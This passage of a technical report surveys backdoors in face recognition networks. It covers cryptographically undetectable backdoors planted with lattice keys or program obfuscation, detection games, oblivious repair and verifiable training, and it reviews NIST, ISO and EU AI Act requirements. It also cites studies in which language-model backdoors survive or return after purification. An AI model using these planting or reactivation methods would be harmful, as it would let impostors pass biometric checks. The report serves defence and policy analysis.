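The key is a list $z$ of plus and minus ones, one for each input value, that the first layer maps almost to zero ($Az \approx 0$). An image $x$ and the altered image $x+z$ therefore get nearly the same output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find any two images whose outputs are as close. This is an advantage over the lattice version by Goldwasser and colleagues, where, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

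Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor in a network that computes embeddings of clothing pictures. A picture of a boot with the key added was closer to the original picture than a picture of another boot was. The first layer reduced 784 values to 256. For these sizes the formula above gives 0.57, which guarantees very little, and they leave the exact figure to future work. In separate tests with 100 inputs, the planted key reduced the first layer's output to about 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the best search algorithm they tried got no lower than 0.03. But they acknowledge that keys this strong make the backdoor statistically detectable, although it may still be computationally undetectable.

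The theorem provides something weaker than a false match, which would require nearly identical embeddings for two different people. Changing every pixel value by one leaves a photograph looking the same, so the system is right to match it to the original. If the attacker multiplies $z$ by a large number before adding it, noise hides the face, but the network still matches the picture to the person in the original photograph. An attacker could use this to submit a picture that no guard would recognise, but they would need a photograph of the target, and their own face would still not match the target's. A network with this backdoor can therefore satisfy the formulas for both impersonation and evasion.

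Statistical undetectability also constrains behavioural definitions, because any property that holds for every backdoored network must hold for nearly every honest one too. Otherwise, checking for the property would distinguish the two. Every backdoored network has pairs of images with almost identical outputs, so nearly every honest network of this kind has them as well, although in a backdoored network the attacker knows where they are.

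Ordinary face networks do not meet the theorems' conditions, because their first layers are trained and their ReLU neurons reduce the distance between some inputs to zero. A developer could still build a network with a random first layer that does meet them, and a buyer should then ask where the random numbers came from.

### Hard networks that an attacker can make

Wurm's theorem that finding a trigger is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete covers only the worst case and does not show an attacker how to make a network that is hard to check. The cryptographic theorems assume that randomly generated problems are hard. Under that assumption, an attacker can produce as many hard-to-check networks as they like and keep the key to each. For the lattice problems used here, random cases are hard if the worst cases are, because an efficient method for random cases would also give one for the worst cases. Planted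 clique has no comparable guarantee. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) cites as evidence of its hardness decades of failed attempts to solve it, along with proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot.

### Whether the results of 2026 change the assumptions

Artificial intelligence overturned several beliefs about hard problems in 2026, so the assumptions behind these theorems need checking. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlines the argument. The new method is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it does not contradict the backdoor theorems, which assume only that no polynomial method exists.

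The refutation may still lead to faster attacks on lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses one of its theorems to derive such an attack on some versions of learning with errors, a lattice problem on which much new cryptography relies. The running time is again less than exponential but more than polynomial, and the paper does not claim the attack is practical. ChatGPT wrote the text at Smart's prompting.

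The result announced at the end of November is more relevant. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that an AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two versions of learning with errors that use lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly worse than polynomial, but its constants are apparently so large that it would be impractical even on a full-scale quantum computer. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) states that it does not break lattice-based cryptography.

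The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on general lattices, which lack this extra structure, so the theorems appear to hold. Extending the algorithm to general lattices would put them in doubt, at least against an evaluator with a quantum computer. The most vulnerable result would be a variant by Bogdanov and colleagues in which the first layer has a single output, because it assumes that lattice problems take far more than quasi-polynomial time.

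The 2026 paper on planted clique improves the algorithms for finding hidden cliques of about $\sqrt n$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes. It reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for much smaller cliques, the case that matters for sparse PCA. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes little difference because planted clique was already known to be solvable in quasi-polynomial time, which is less than exponential.

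If one of these assumptions failed, evaluators would benefit. A fast method for sparse PCA, for example, could expose the signal that Choudhary and colleagues hide in the noise.

### Checks that the theorems leave standing

A correct proof that a network has no trigger in a declared class remains correct, whatever the cryptography. What the theorems limit is how often such a proof can succeed. Suppose an efficient method never clears a network that has a trigger in the class, and that it clears a share $p$ of honest networks. Someone could use it as a test for the backdoor, and its advantage would be $p$. If no efficient test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then

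$$p \le \varepsilon,$$

so the method must leave almost all honest networks without a verdict.

This limit applies only if the class contains the undetectable trigger and the theorem covers the way the honest networks were trained. All layers of Pham and Sun's digit networks were trained, and the declared triggers were small patches, so their 455 proofs are consistent with the theorems. The limit on efficient tests also does not apply to verifiers that may take exponential time, at least for networks small enough for them to finish.

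The white-box attacks on random-feature models and the attack by Bogdanov and colleagues change only the training randomness, so controlling that randomness defeats them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. The developer must also prove that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with these numbers. That proof would also expose later changes to the weights, including those made by Choudhary and colleagues.

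Proofs of honest training take considerably more computing than the training itself. They are also more useful to a client who rents computing power than to one who buys expertise. A typical face recognition supplier chooses the algorithm and collects the photographs. If the photographs are poisoned, a proof that the supplier trained honestly on them would not help the buyer. The proof also would not rule out natural triggers, such as the celebrity's red sunglasses.

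Other methods try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Further training does not reliably do this, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under the usual training steps. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the network's answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get almost the same result, even if an attacker designed the network. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, so the operator needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be. A faint pattern may be small enough for this defence to work, but noise strong enough to hide a pair of sunglasses would probably hide the face as well.

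## Checks that do not require finding the trigger beforehand

The detectors in these theorems must decide whether a given network contains a backdoor. But for the operator of a border gate, it may be enough to recognise a triggered photograph when someone presents it, to repair every network whether or not it has a backdoor, or to check how the supplier made the network.

### A game with a random trigger

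Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat judging a single input as a game. The functions in the game answer yes or no, for example on whether to accept a photograph as Alice, and all come from a fixed class $\mathcal F$, such as all networks of one design. The trigger is a whole photograph, not a pair of glasses that someone could add to any photograph.

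1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of ordinary photographs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary photographs:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

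4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random photograph or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is. They can read the function they received and see its answers on as many random photographs as they like.

The defence works only if the trigger is drawn at random after $f$ is chosen. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one photograph. An attacker who knew the trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could pick an $f$ that accepts only $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that accepts only some other random photograph. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a photograph that the function rejects, and could only guess which function it had. In the actual game, $f$ almost certainly rejects the trigger because the trigger is drawn later. So $f^*$ has to accept it, and the defender wins by raising the alarm whenever the function accepts the photograph.

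### How rare the altered answers must be

The main theorem uses the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that accept any similarity score above some threshold has VC dimension 1. A single score can be accepted or rejected, depending on the threshold, but with two different scores, no threshold accepts the lower one and rejects the higher one.

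If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that they can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence therefore succeeds almost always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

The defender labels a random sample of photographs with the function they received, trains a new function on the sample, and runs it on the suspect photograph. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new function approximates the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the photograph if most of the new functions disagree with the received one.

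Suppose the embedding network is fixed and the attacker can choose only the enrolled embedding and the match threshold. With 512 numbers per embedding, the VC dimension is at most 513. If the attacker alters one answer in a million, each sample can contain 200,000 photographs, and the bound in the proof gives the defender at least a 99.2% chance of winning. If the attacker alters one answer in 10,000, the bound guarantees the defender nothing better than guessing.

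An attacker who controls the whole network has far more freedom. A network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of weights. If it were a million, the defender would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 1.5 billion to have a 99% chance of winning. The defender would have to train about 900 new networks by the proof's formula, each on 300 million photographs. Fewer networks would probably be enough in practice, but a gate still could not repeat this training for every traveller.

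The guarantee also does not cover a trigger that the attacker chooses, such as the sunglasses in a sunglasses backdoor. The new functions are accurate on most random photographs, but an attacker who can choose any photograph could pick one that they get wrong.

### Why no efficient method covers every network

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. A faster method can replace it if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from a manageable number of random examples.

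For some classes of functions, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. With uniformly random inputs, the chance of reaching one particular end point after 30 questions is about one in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 end points, at most about one input in a million gets that far. An attacker who may change the tree's output on only very few inputs has to do so at end points that inputs rarely reach. The defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input and flag the input if there are too many.

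Christiano and colleagues prove that no such method works for all circuits, which are yes-or-no programs of reasonable size. They assume that one-way functions exist and that an efficient procedure can scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random but are determined by a secret key. To plant the backdoor, they remove the part of the key that determines the answer on $x^*$, hard-code the opposite answer, and scramble the program. Without the missing part of the key, the correct answer on $x^*$ looks random, so the defender cannot tell that the attacker reversed it. The original and backdoored functions differ only on $x^*$. A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win, but an efficient one can do no better than guess.

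Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. This result does not settle whether ordinarily trained networks are as hard to check, and nobody has proved it either way for face networks.

### Asking other models to look at the photograph

A practical screen can examine the photograph alone, without inspecting the network. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents TrueBiometric, which runs each image through five commercial vision-language models, AI systems that can answer questions about pictures. If at least three of them flag a suspicious artefact, TrueBiometric treats the image as altered.

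The tests used 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces (PubFig and LFW) and one of everyday objects. The alterations were digital make-up or patches. The table gives the results for the face collections.

| Model | PubFig: altered images caught (of 10) | PubFig: clean images flagged (of 90) | LFW: altered images caught (of 17) | LFW: clean images flagged (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
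| Grok-3 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 43 | 17 | 6 |
| ChatGPT o4-mini-high | 10 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 5 | 17 | 1 |

The vote caught all 27 altered faces and flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones, or 3.5%. With so few altered faces, the true miss rate could be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence. The vote did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 alone, although nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best.

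The test was easier than detecting a real attack would be. The instructions to the models named lipstick, eyeshadow, patches and stickers as things to look for, which covers both kinds of alteration. Wahida and colleagues did not test real objects in front of a camera, or an attacker who adapts the trigger to the five models. Newer vision-language models would probably find digital artefacts more reliably. But ordinary sunglasses are not artefacts, and neither is the bare face of an attacker with a master key. A screen that flagged all sunglasses would catch an attacker who used them as a trigger, but it would also stop everyone else who wears them.

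Flagged images go to a second stage, which adds calculated noise until a classifier gives the correct name. This stage succeeded on every altered image, but it needs a classifier trained only on clean data and the person's true identity, which is what a system at a gate is meant to determine. On LFW, the noise could change a pixel by up to 66% of the brightness range. With that much freedom, an optimiser can shift a classifier's output for almost any photograph towards almost any name, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the noise removed the trigger.

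Each photograph also requires five calls to outside services. Wahida and colleagues acknowledge delays, varying answers, usage limits and privacy constraints. A border agency would have to send every traveller's face to several companies.

### Repair without detection

If a repair works on every network, nobody needs to know which ones have backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their undetectable attack that research should prioritise defences of this kind. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that such repairs are possible for some kinds of task.

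The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ without relying on the answer for that particular pair, one picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

$$(x+u)+(y-u).$$

This takes three calls, all on inputs that depend on $u$. The result is wrong at most about 39% of the time, and the majority answer over 101 repetitions is wrong about 1% of the time. An attacker who arranged a wrong answer for one chosen pair gains nothing, because the program is almost never run on that pair.

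A similar method works if the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. It estimates the correct output at a point $x^*$ by querying the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolating. If the model outputs 10 at distance 4 from $x^*$ and 12 at distance 5 in the same direction, the output at $x^*$ should be 2. The method repeats this with other lines and takes the median. It needs only black-box access and no clean data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input.

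But extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the two answers were 10.1 and 11.9, the result would be 2.9 instead of 2. In the basic theorem, the model's ordinary errors must be $20n$ times smaller than the acceptable error, where $n$ is the number of input values. For an aligned face image, that factor is about 750,000. For polynomials of degree $d$, the magnification is about $(nd^2)^d$, which is more than 20 billion for such an image when $d=2$.

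Goldwasser and colleagues also cover a class of functions on yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the method produces a complete clean model. It uses the suspect model only to find which input patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data.

The repaired answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The attacker may choose the input, unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. The guarantee also requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample.

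Face recognition does not fit the assumptions. The linear theorem requires inputs spread evenly over a simple region, but real faces occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. There is also no reason to think a person's identity is close to a linear or low-degree function of the pixels. The comparison with a stored embedding is simple enough, but the backdoor is usually in the network that computes the embedding.

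The noise-averaging defence described earlier does not need this assumption about the task, but it relies on the network being right for most images near the photograph. An attacker can make the network wrong for all of those nearby images without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

### Repairs that come undone

Developers more often repair a network by fine-tuning it (training it further on clean data) or pruning it (removing some of its neurons or weights). According to *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), these repairs still depend heavily on adequate clean data. The buyer of a face recognition system may not have such data, although the supplier does.

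Even fine-tuning on plenty of clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoored network that retrieves documents in answer to questions. After fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, the network still performed much worse on questions with the trigger than on ordinary ones. The researchers also planted a second backdoor, then trained the network to forget it, hoping that the original would disappear too. The second backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor remained.

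A success rate of zero after a repair can also be misleading. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a repair reduced the success rate of a backdoor in a language model to 0%, but one round of training on five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. Models that had never had the backdoor stayed at 0% after the same training, so the repaired model must have kept something that made relearning easy.

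Other types of network behave similarly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after pruning. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested repairs on an image classifier. Only one existing method resisted reactivation, and it failed against several types of attack. The paper's new method kept the average attack success rate after reactivation to about 12%.

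None of these experiments used a face embedding network. Reactivation requires training the repaired network on poisoned examples, so it matters to an operator who updates the network with new photographs from the same supplier, but not to one who never changes it. Alternative triggers may still work on a repaired network without further training.

### Repeating the training

An auditor can check how the supplier made the network instead of examining the network itself. The supplier first computes a hash of every photograph, label and program file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier then signs the hashes, which commits it to these files and lets an investigator later establish who vouched for them. But the signatures do not show that the delivered network came from those files. To check that, the auditor has to repeat the training and compare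 the resulting weights with the delivered ones.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its random choices, is not enough in practice to make the second run identical to the first. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that rounding differences between processors, which also mislead verifiers, accumulate during training until the weights clearly diverge. An auditor could accept weights that are close, but other researchers have forged training records that pass such comparisons.

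Srivastava and colleagues make the two runs match exactly. The trainer and auditor both calculate at a higher precision than they need and round after each operation. This removes most differences, but not those at a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one processor might get 2.4999 and round down while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds up. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

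Both parties also store hashes of the weights at regular checkpoints and combine them into a single hash for the whole run. If the combined hashes differ, a binary search finds where the runs diverged. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then recompute only the disputed stretch to find out which party is wrong.

The method produced identical weights on three types of graphics processor, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a language model with 117 million. Compared with ordinary training, the supplier's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for the image classifier took up at least 91 megabytes per training step, or about 7 terabytes for 100 passes through 50,000 small photographs. A face network trained on millions of larger photographs would need far more storage.

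The auditor must also see the training photographs, which a face recognition supplier may be unable or unwilling to share. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the training was correct without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite one such system that needed 22 minutes for one training step with 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. At that speed, a single pass through 50,000 images would take the zero-knowledge system 48 days.

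A match shows that the declared code, data and seed produce the delivered weights, so nobody edited the weights after training. But a malicious seed would have the same effect in both runs, so the supplier still should not control the randomness. If training started from a downloaded network, a match does not rule out a backdoor in that network, because both runs start from it.

### Poisoned photographs in an honest training run

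Repeating the training does not detect poisoned data either. If the supplier signs a training set that includes the mislabelled photographs of people in red sunglasses, the auditor's run produces the same backdoored network and all the hashes match.

A training record still limits what an attacker can do. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the attacker can only change the labels of the training data, a secret key cannot protect the resulting backdoor. The training procedure has to learn from the poisoned examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the network, so the attack fails.

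Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Kaneko tried two rules, each with a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when the rule was based on a hard lattice problem.

The theorem helps mainly after an attack has been discovered, since the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs. The recorded training set may contain them, but nothing marks them as poisoned. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned images themselves, because information about the trigger then enters through the images as well as the labels.

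### Networks from different suppliers

The pairing method of Unnervik and colleagues runs two networks side by side, which doubles the computing needed to check each face. But fitting the formula that translates one network's embeddings into the other's took only about 13,000 unlabelled photographs and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics processor.

An alarm shows that the two networks disagree about a face, but not which network is wrong. The investigator gets the photograph that probably contains the trigger and the two identities involved, without knowing which one is the impostor. Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding more networks to identify the faulty one. If three networks from unrelated suppliers decided by majority vote, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them.

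Unnervik and colleagues also suspect that more effective backdoors are easier to detect this way, because the closer one network places a triggered face to the victim, the more its output differs from the other network's. Some of their own backdoors worked poorly and produced only mild disagreement, which may explain part of the miss rate. They have not yet tested this.

Agreement between networks is reassuring only if their mistakes differ. Tao and colleagues used natural triggers to show that networks trained on the same images often make the same mistakes, even if nobody has tampered with the images. An operator should therefore ask how much the suppliers' training sets overlap. Comparing signed lists of hashes would reveal identical files without exposing the photographs, but it would miss resized copies, which have different hashes.

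## What current evaluations and laws require of face recognition suppliers

An operator can write any of these checks into a purchase contract, but no official rule requires them. As of December 2026, neither NIST's evaluations, nor the ISO/IEC standards for biometric testing, nor the EU's AI Act requires a face recognition supplier to test for hidden triggers. Some of their existing requirements could be extended to cover triggers with little effort.

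### The NIST evaluations

NIST runs two programmes that evaluate face software. According to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other processing of face images. Both run continuously, and a supplier can submit new software to the main tracks every four months.

Suppliers send NIST working software, but no account of how they made it. NIST's *FRVT Ongoing 1:1*, which uses the programme's former name, sets out a common interface for one-to-one verification so that NIST can run all suppliers' software in the same way. Neurotechnology, a participating vendor, counts six test scenarios, including photographs from border crossings and kiosks. NIST mainly measures accuracy, followed by figures such as speed and memory use. For verification, it reports the false non-match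 rate at a fixed false match rate.

NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* lists tracks on verification, search, demographic differences, face masks, twins, image quality, anti-spoofing and age estimation, among others, but none on backdoors. The face mask track is the closest to a test with a declared trigger. It would probably expose a backdoor triggered by any ordinary mask, but not one triggered only by a single printed pattern.

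Another track concerns morphs, pictures that blend two faces so that both people can use the same passport. The merging backdoor of Zehavi and colleagues has the same effect but leaves the photographs unaltered, so even a perfect morph detector would not flag them.

NIST effectively has black-box access to the software, so it could also add glasses, hats and stickers to photographs it already has and run the software again, without asking suppliers for anything new. It also has far more networks to compare than any buyer, since its results table lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers, by Neurotechnology's count. A pair of glasses that fooled only one of them would deserve a closer look, because a natural trigger would be more likely to fool several networks trained on the same images.

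For now, a good FRTE score is evidence about how software performs on faces like those in the test images, which are unlikely to show anyone with the trigger. The score also applies only to the software that NIST received. A supplier could deliberately submit a clean network and sell a backdoored one, or unknowingly introduce a backdoor in an update between submissions. To rule out either case, a buyer would need a record linking the delivered files to the submitted ones.

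### Testing standards and the list of fakes

ISO/IEC 19795 is the international standard for measuring the accuracy of biometric systems. It distinguishes tests of software on stored images, tests of a complete system with volunteers, and tests of a system in everyday use. The second and third kinds include the camera and the anti-spoofing stage, so they could show how well a trigger works in the whole system. But the standard does not cover people who deliberately try to defeat the system, so a laboratory can follow it without testing any triggers.

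ISO/IEC 30107-3, the anti-spoofing standard mentioned earlier, does cover deliberate attacks. Its list of attack types corresponds to the trigger class $T$. Each type, called a species, contains objects made by the same method, such as silicone masks of different people. The standard specifies how to measure and report the error rate for each species, but the buyer or a certification scheme has to set the limit $\theta$.

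The difference from a trigger class is in the averaging. Suppose a laboratory treats sunglasses as one species and presents 50 pairs ten times each. One pair is the trigger and works every time, while the others never work. The error rate for the species is

$$\frac{10}{500} = 2\%,$$

so the system passes at $\theta = 0.10$. In a trigger class, each pair is a separate member. The trigger pair has a success rate of 100%, and the system fails.

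Averaging over a species makes sense for masks, because a buyer wants to know how well the system resists silicone masks in general. It works badly for backdoors, because one member of the species may be dangerous and the rest harmless. For example, the backdoor of Iwamatsu and colleagues let one particular person's face on a screen pass as live. A laboratory that tested the system with 50 other people's faces on screens would miss this backdoor.

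The standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes assessments of overall system security (IEC, 2023). It therefore does not cover an attacker who uploads an image file directly or poisons the training data. The bare face of an attacker with a master key would also fit poorly in a list of fakes, because the face is real.

The laboratory needs only the device and the fakes, so its access is again black-box. ISO/IEC (2023) lists independent test laboratories and buyers among its intended users. They could add wearable triggers to the list of instruments and report each object separately. This would provide evidence about those objects, but the laboratory would still have to guess which ones to include.

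### What the AI Act says about poisoning

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more explicit about how backdoors enter a system. Article 15, as adopted in 2024 (European Commission, *Article 15*), requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Suppliers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The same requirement covers adversarial examples and "model flaws".

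This wording fits some backdoors better than others. Mislabelled photographs from an outside data supplier count as data poisoning, and a backdoor in a downloaded network that the developer trains further counts as model poisoning. Zehavi and colleagues' edit to a finished network is neither, although the general duty to withstand tampering probably covers it. The wording also fits poorly when a supplier plants a backdoor in its own product, because the supplier is hardly an unauthorised third party.

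The celebrity's red sunglasses involve no attacker, so an operator who wanted to complain about them would have to rely on the words "model flaws", or on a separate duty in Article 15 to make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article therefore mixes a definition based on origin with one based on behaviour, and it is unclear which applies to triggers.

The article also specifies no trigger class, success rate or test. Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how it behaves when a trigger is present. The article does mention technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, and using two networks from different suppliers, as in the pairing method of Unnervik and colleagues, would be a good example.

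### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and many uses of face recognition are not on the high-risk list. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* and, for border uses, its *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Use | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect from camera footage | Yes |
| Searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident | Yes |
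| Live face recognition for identity checks at a border crossing | Yes |
| Stopping banned people who step up to a camera at a stadium entrance | No |
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account | No |
| Admitting staff to secure areas of offices, ports or electricity facilities | No |

For biometrics in general, Article 15's coverage depends on whether the system identifies people remotely, without their active involvement, and not on the damage an impostor could do. Impersonation backdoors are most useful at doors like the staff entrance in the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues, but Article 15 would not cover that entrance even if it led to the control room of a power grid.

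The border gate, this report's running example, is harder to classify. Live recognition against connected databases is high-risk, but verifying travel documents is not. A gate that only compares a traveller with their passport photograph has features of both. Even the final version of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) would not settle such a case, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

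### When the duties begin

No supplier has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

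A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A police force that buys a face search system now could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Article 15 applies, and a private stadium might never have to comply. eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, gives a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components that enter service in those databases before August 2027.

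If retraining a network does not count as a significant change in design, a supplier could replace the weights of an old system every year without triggering the new duties, even though each round of training is another opportunity for poisoning.

### Who would check, and against what

Some high-risk systems will need approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body. The amending law gives remote biometric identification its own category in the list of systems that such bodies can seek authorisation to assess. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body can examine the training data if its task requires it. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

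This is far more access than NIST has, and it is enough for most of the methods described above, including trigger inversion and proofs for small trigger classes. However, the assessor has no instruction to use them. A supplier of a biometric identification system can also do its own assessment if it fully applies the official European standards, so the content of those standards matters even more.

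The standard meant to support the security part of Article 15 is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released it as *prEN 18282* (2026) in May, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the public consultation. The draft has clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to both data poisoning and model poisoning. Its clause on "Poisoning resistance testing" is the closest that European rules come to a backdoor test, but it takes up less than a page. The section on adversarial testing is more detailed, with separate parts on which attacks are relevant, how to design the test and what the attacker knows, all of which a backdoor test would also need.

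The draft's definitions are also open to interpretation. An adversarial example must involve a small perturbation, which covers a faint wave pattern but not a pair of sunglasses. Sunglasses fit better under model evasion, which includes any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. Detection can take place during training or in operation, so a gate that compares two networks on every traveller would count as a detection measure.

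If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a supplier can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A supplier could fairly argue that trigger inversion is not ready for an embedding network with millions of possible targets. The supplier would find it much harder to justify skipping a test with 50 common accessories, because that test needs only photographs and computing time.

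The draft also warns that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. The impossibility theorems support that warning, but a supplier should still state which triggers it has tested and how often each one worked.

### Guidance that binds nobody

A separate NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on AI systems and the available defences. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. Nobody submits a system for testing under it, so it gives a buyer no evidence about any particular network. Its main use is to supply common terms for a contract, so that buyer and supplier agree on what poisoning means.

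The document acknowledges the limits of defence. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned in an earlier edition that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems. That edition also discussed the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. It advised that, if such attacks proved practical, organisations would have to control who can access a model throughout its life and vet the components they get from others. These supply-chain measures do not depend on finding the trigger.

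European bodies have also published guidance. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, has a chapter on mitigating backdoor attacks. *Cybersecurity guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA, gives recommendations to follow until the European standards are ready. Neither document is binding, but a buyer can make them binding by naming them in the contract, together with a trigger class and a value of $\theta$.
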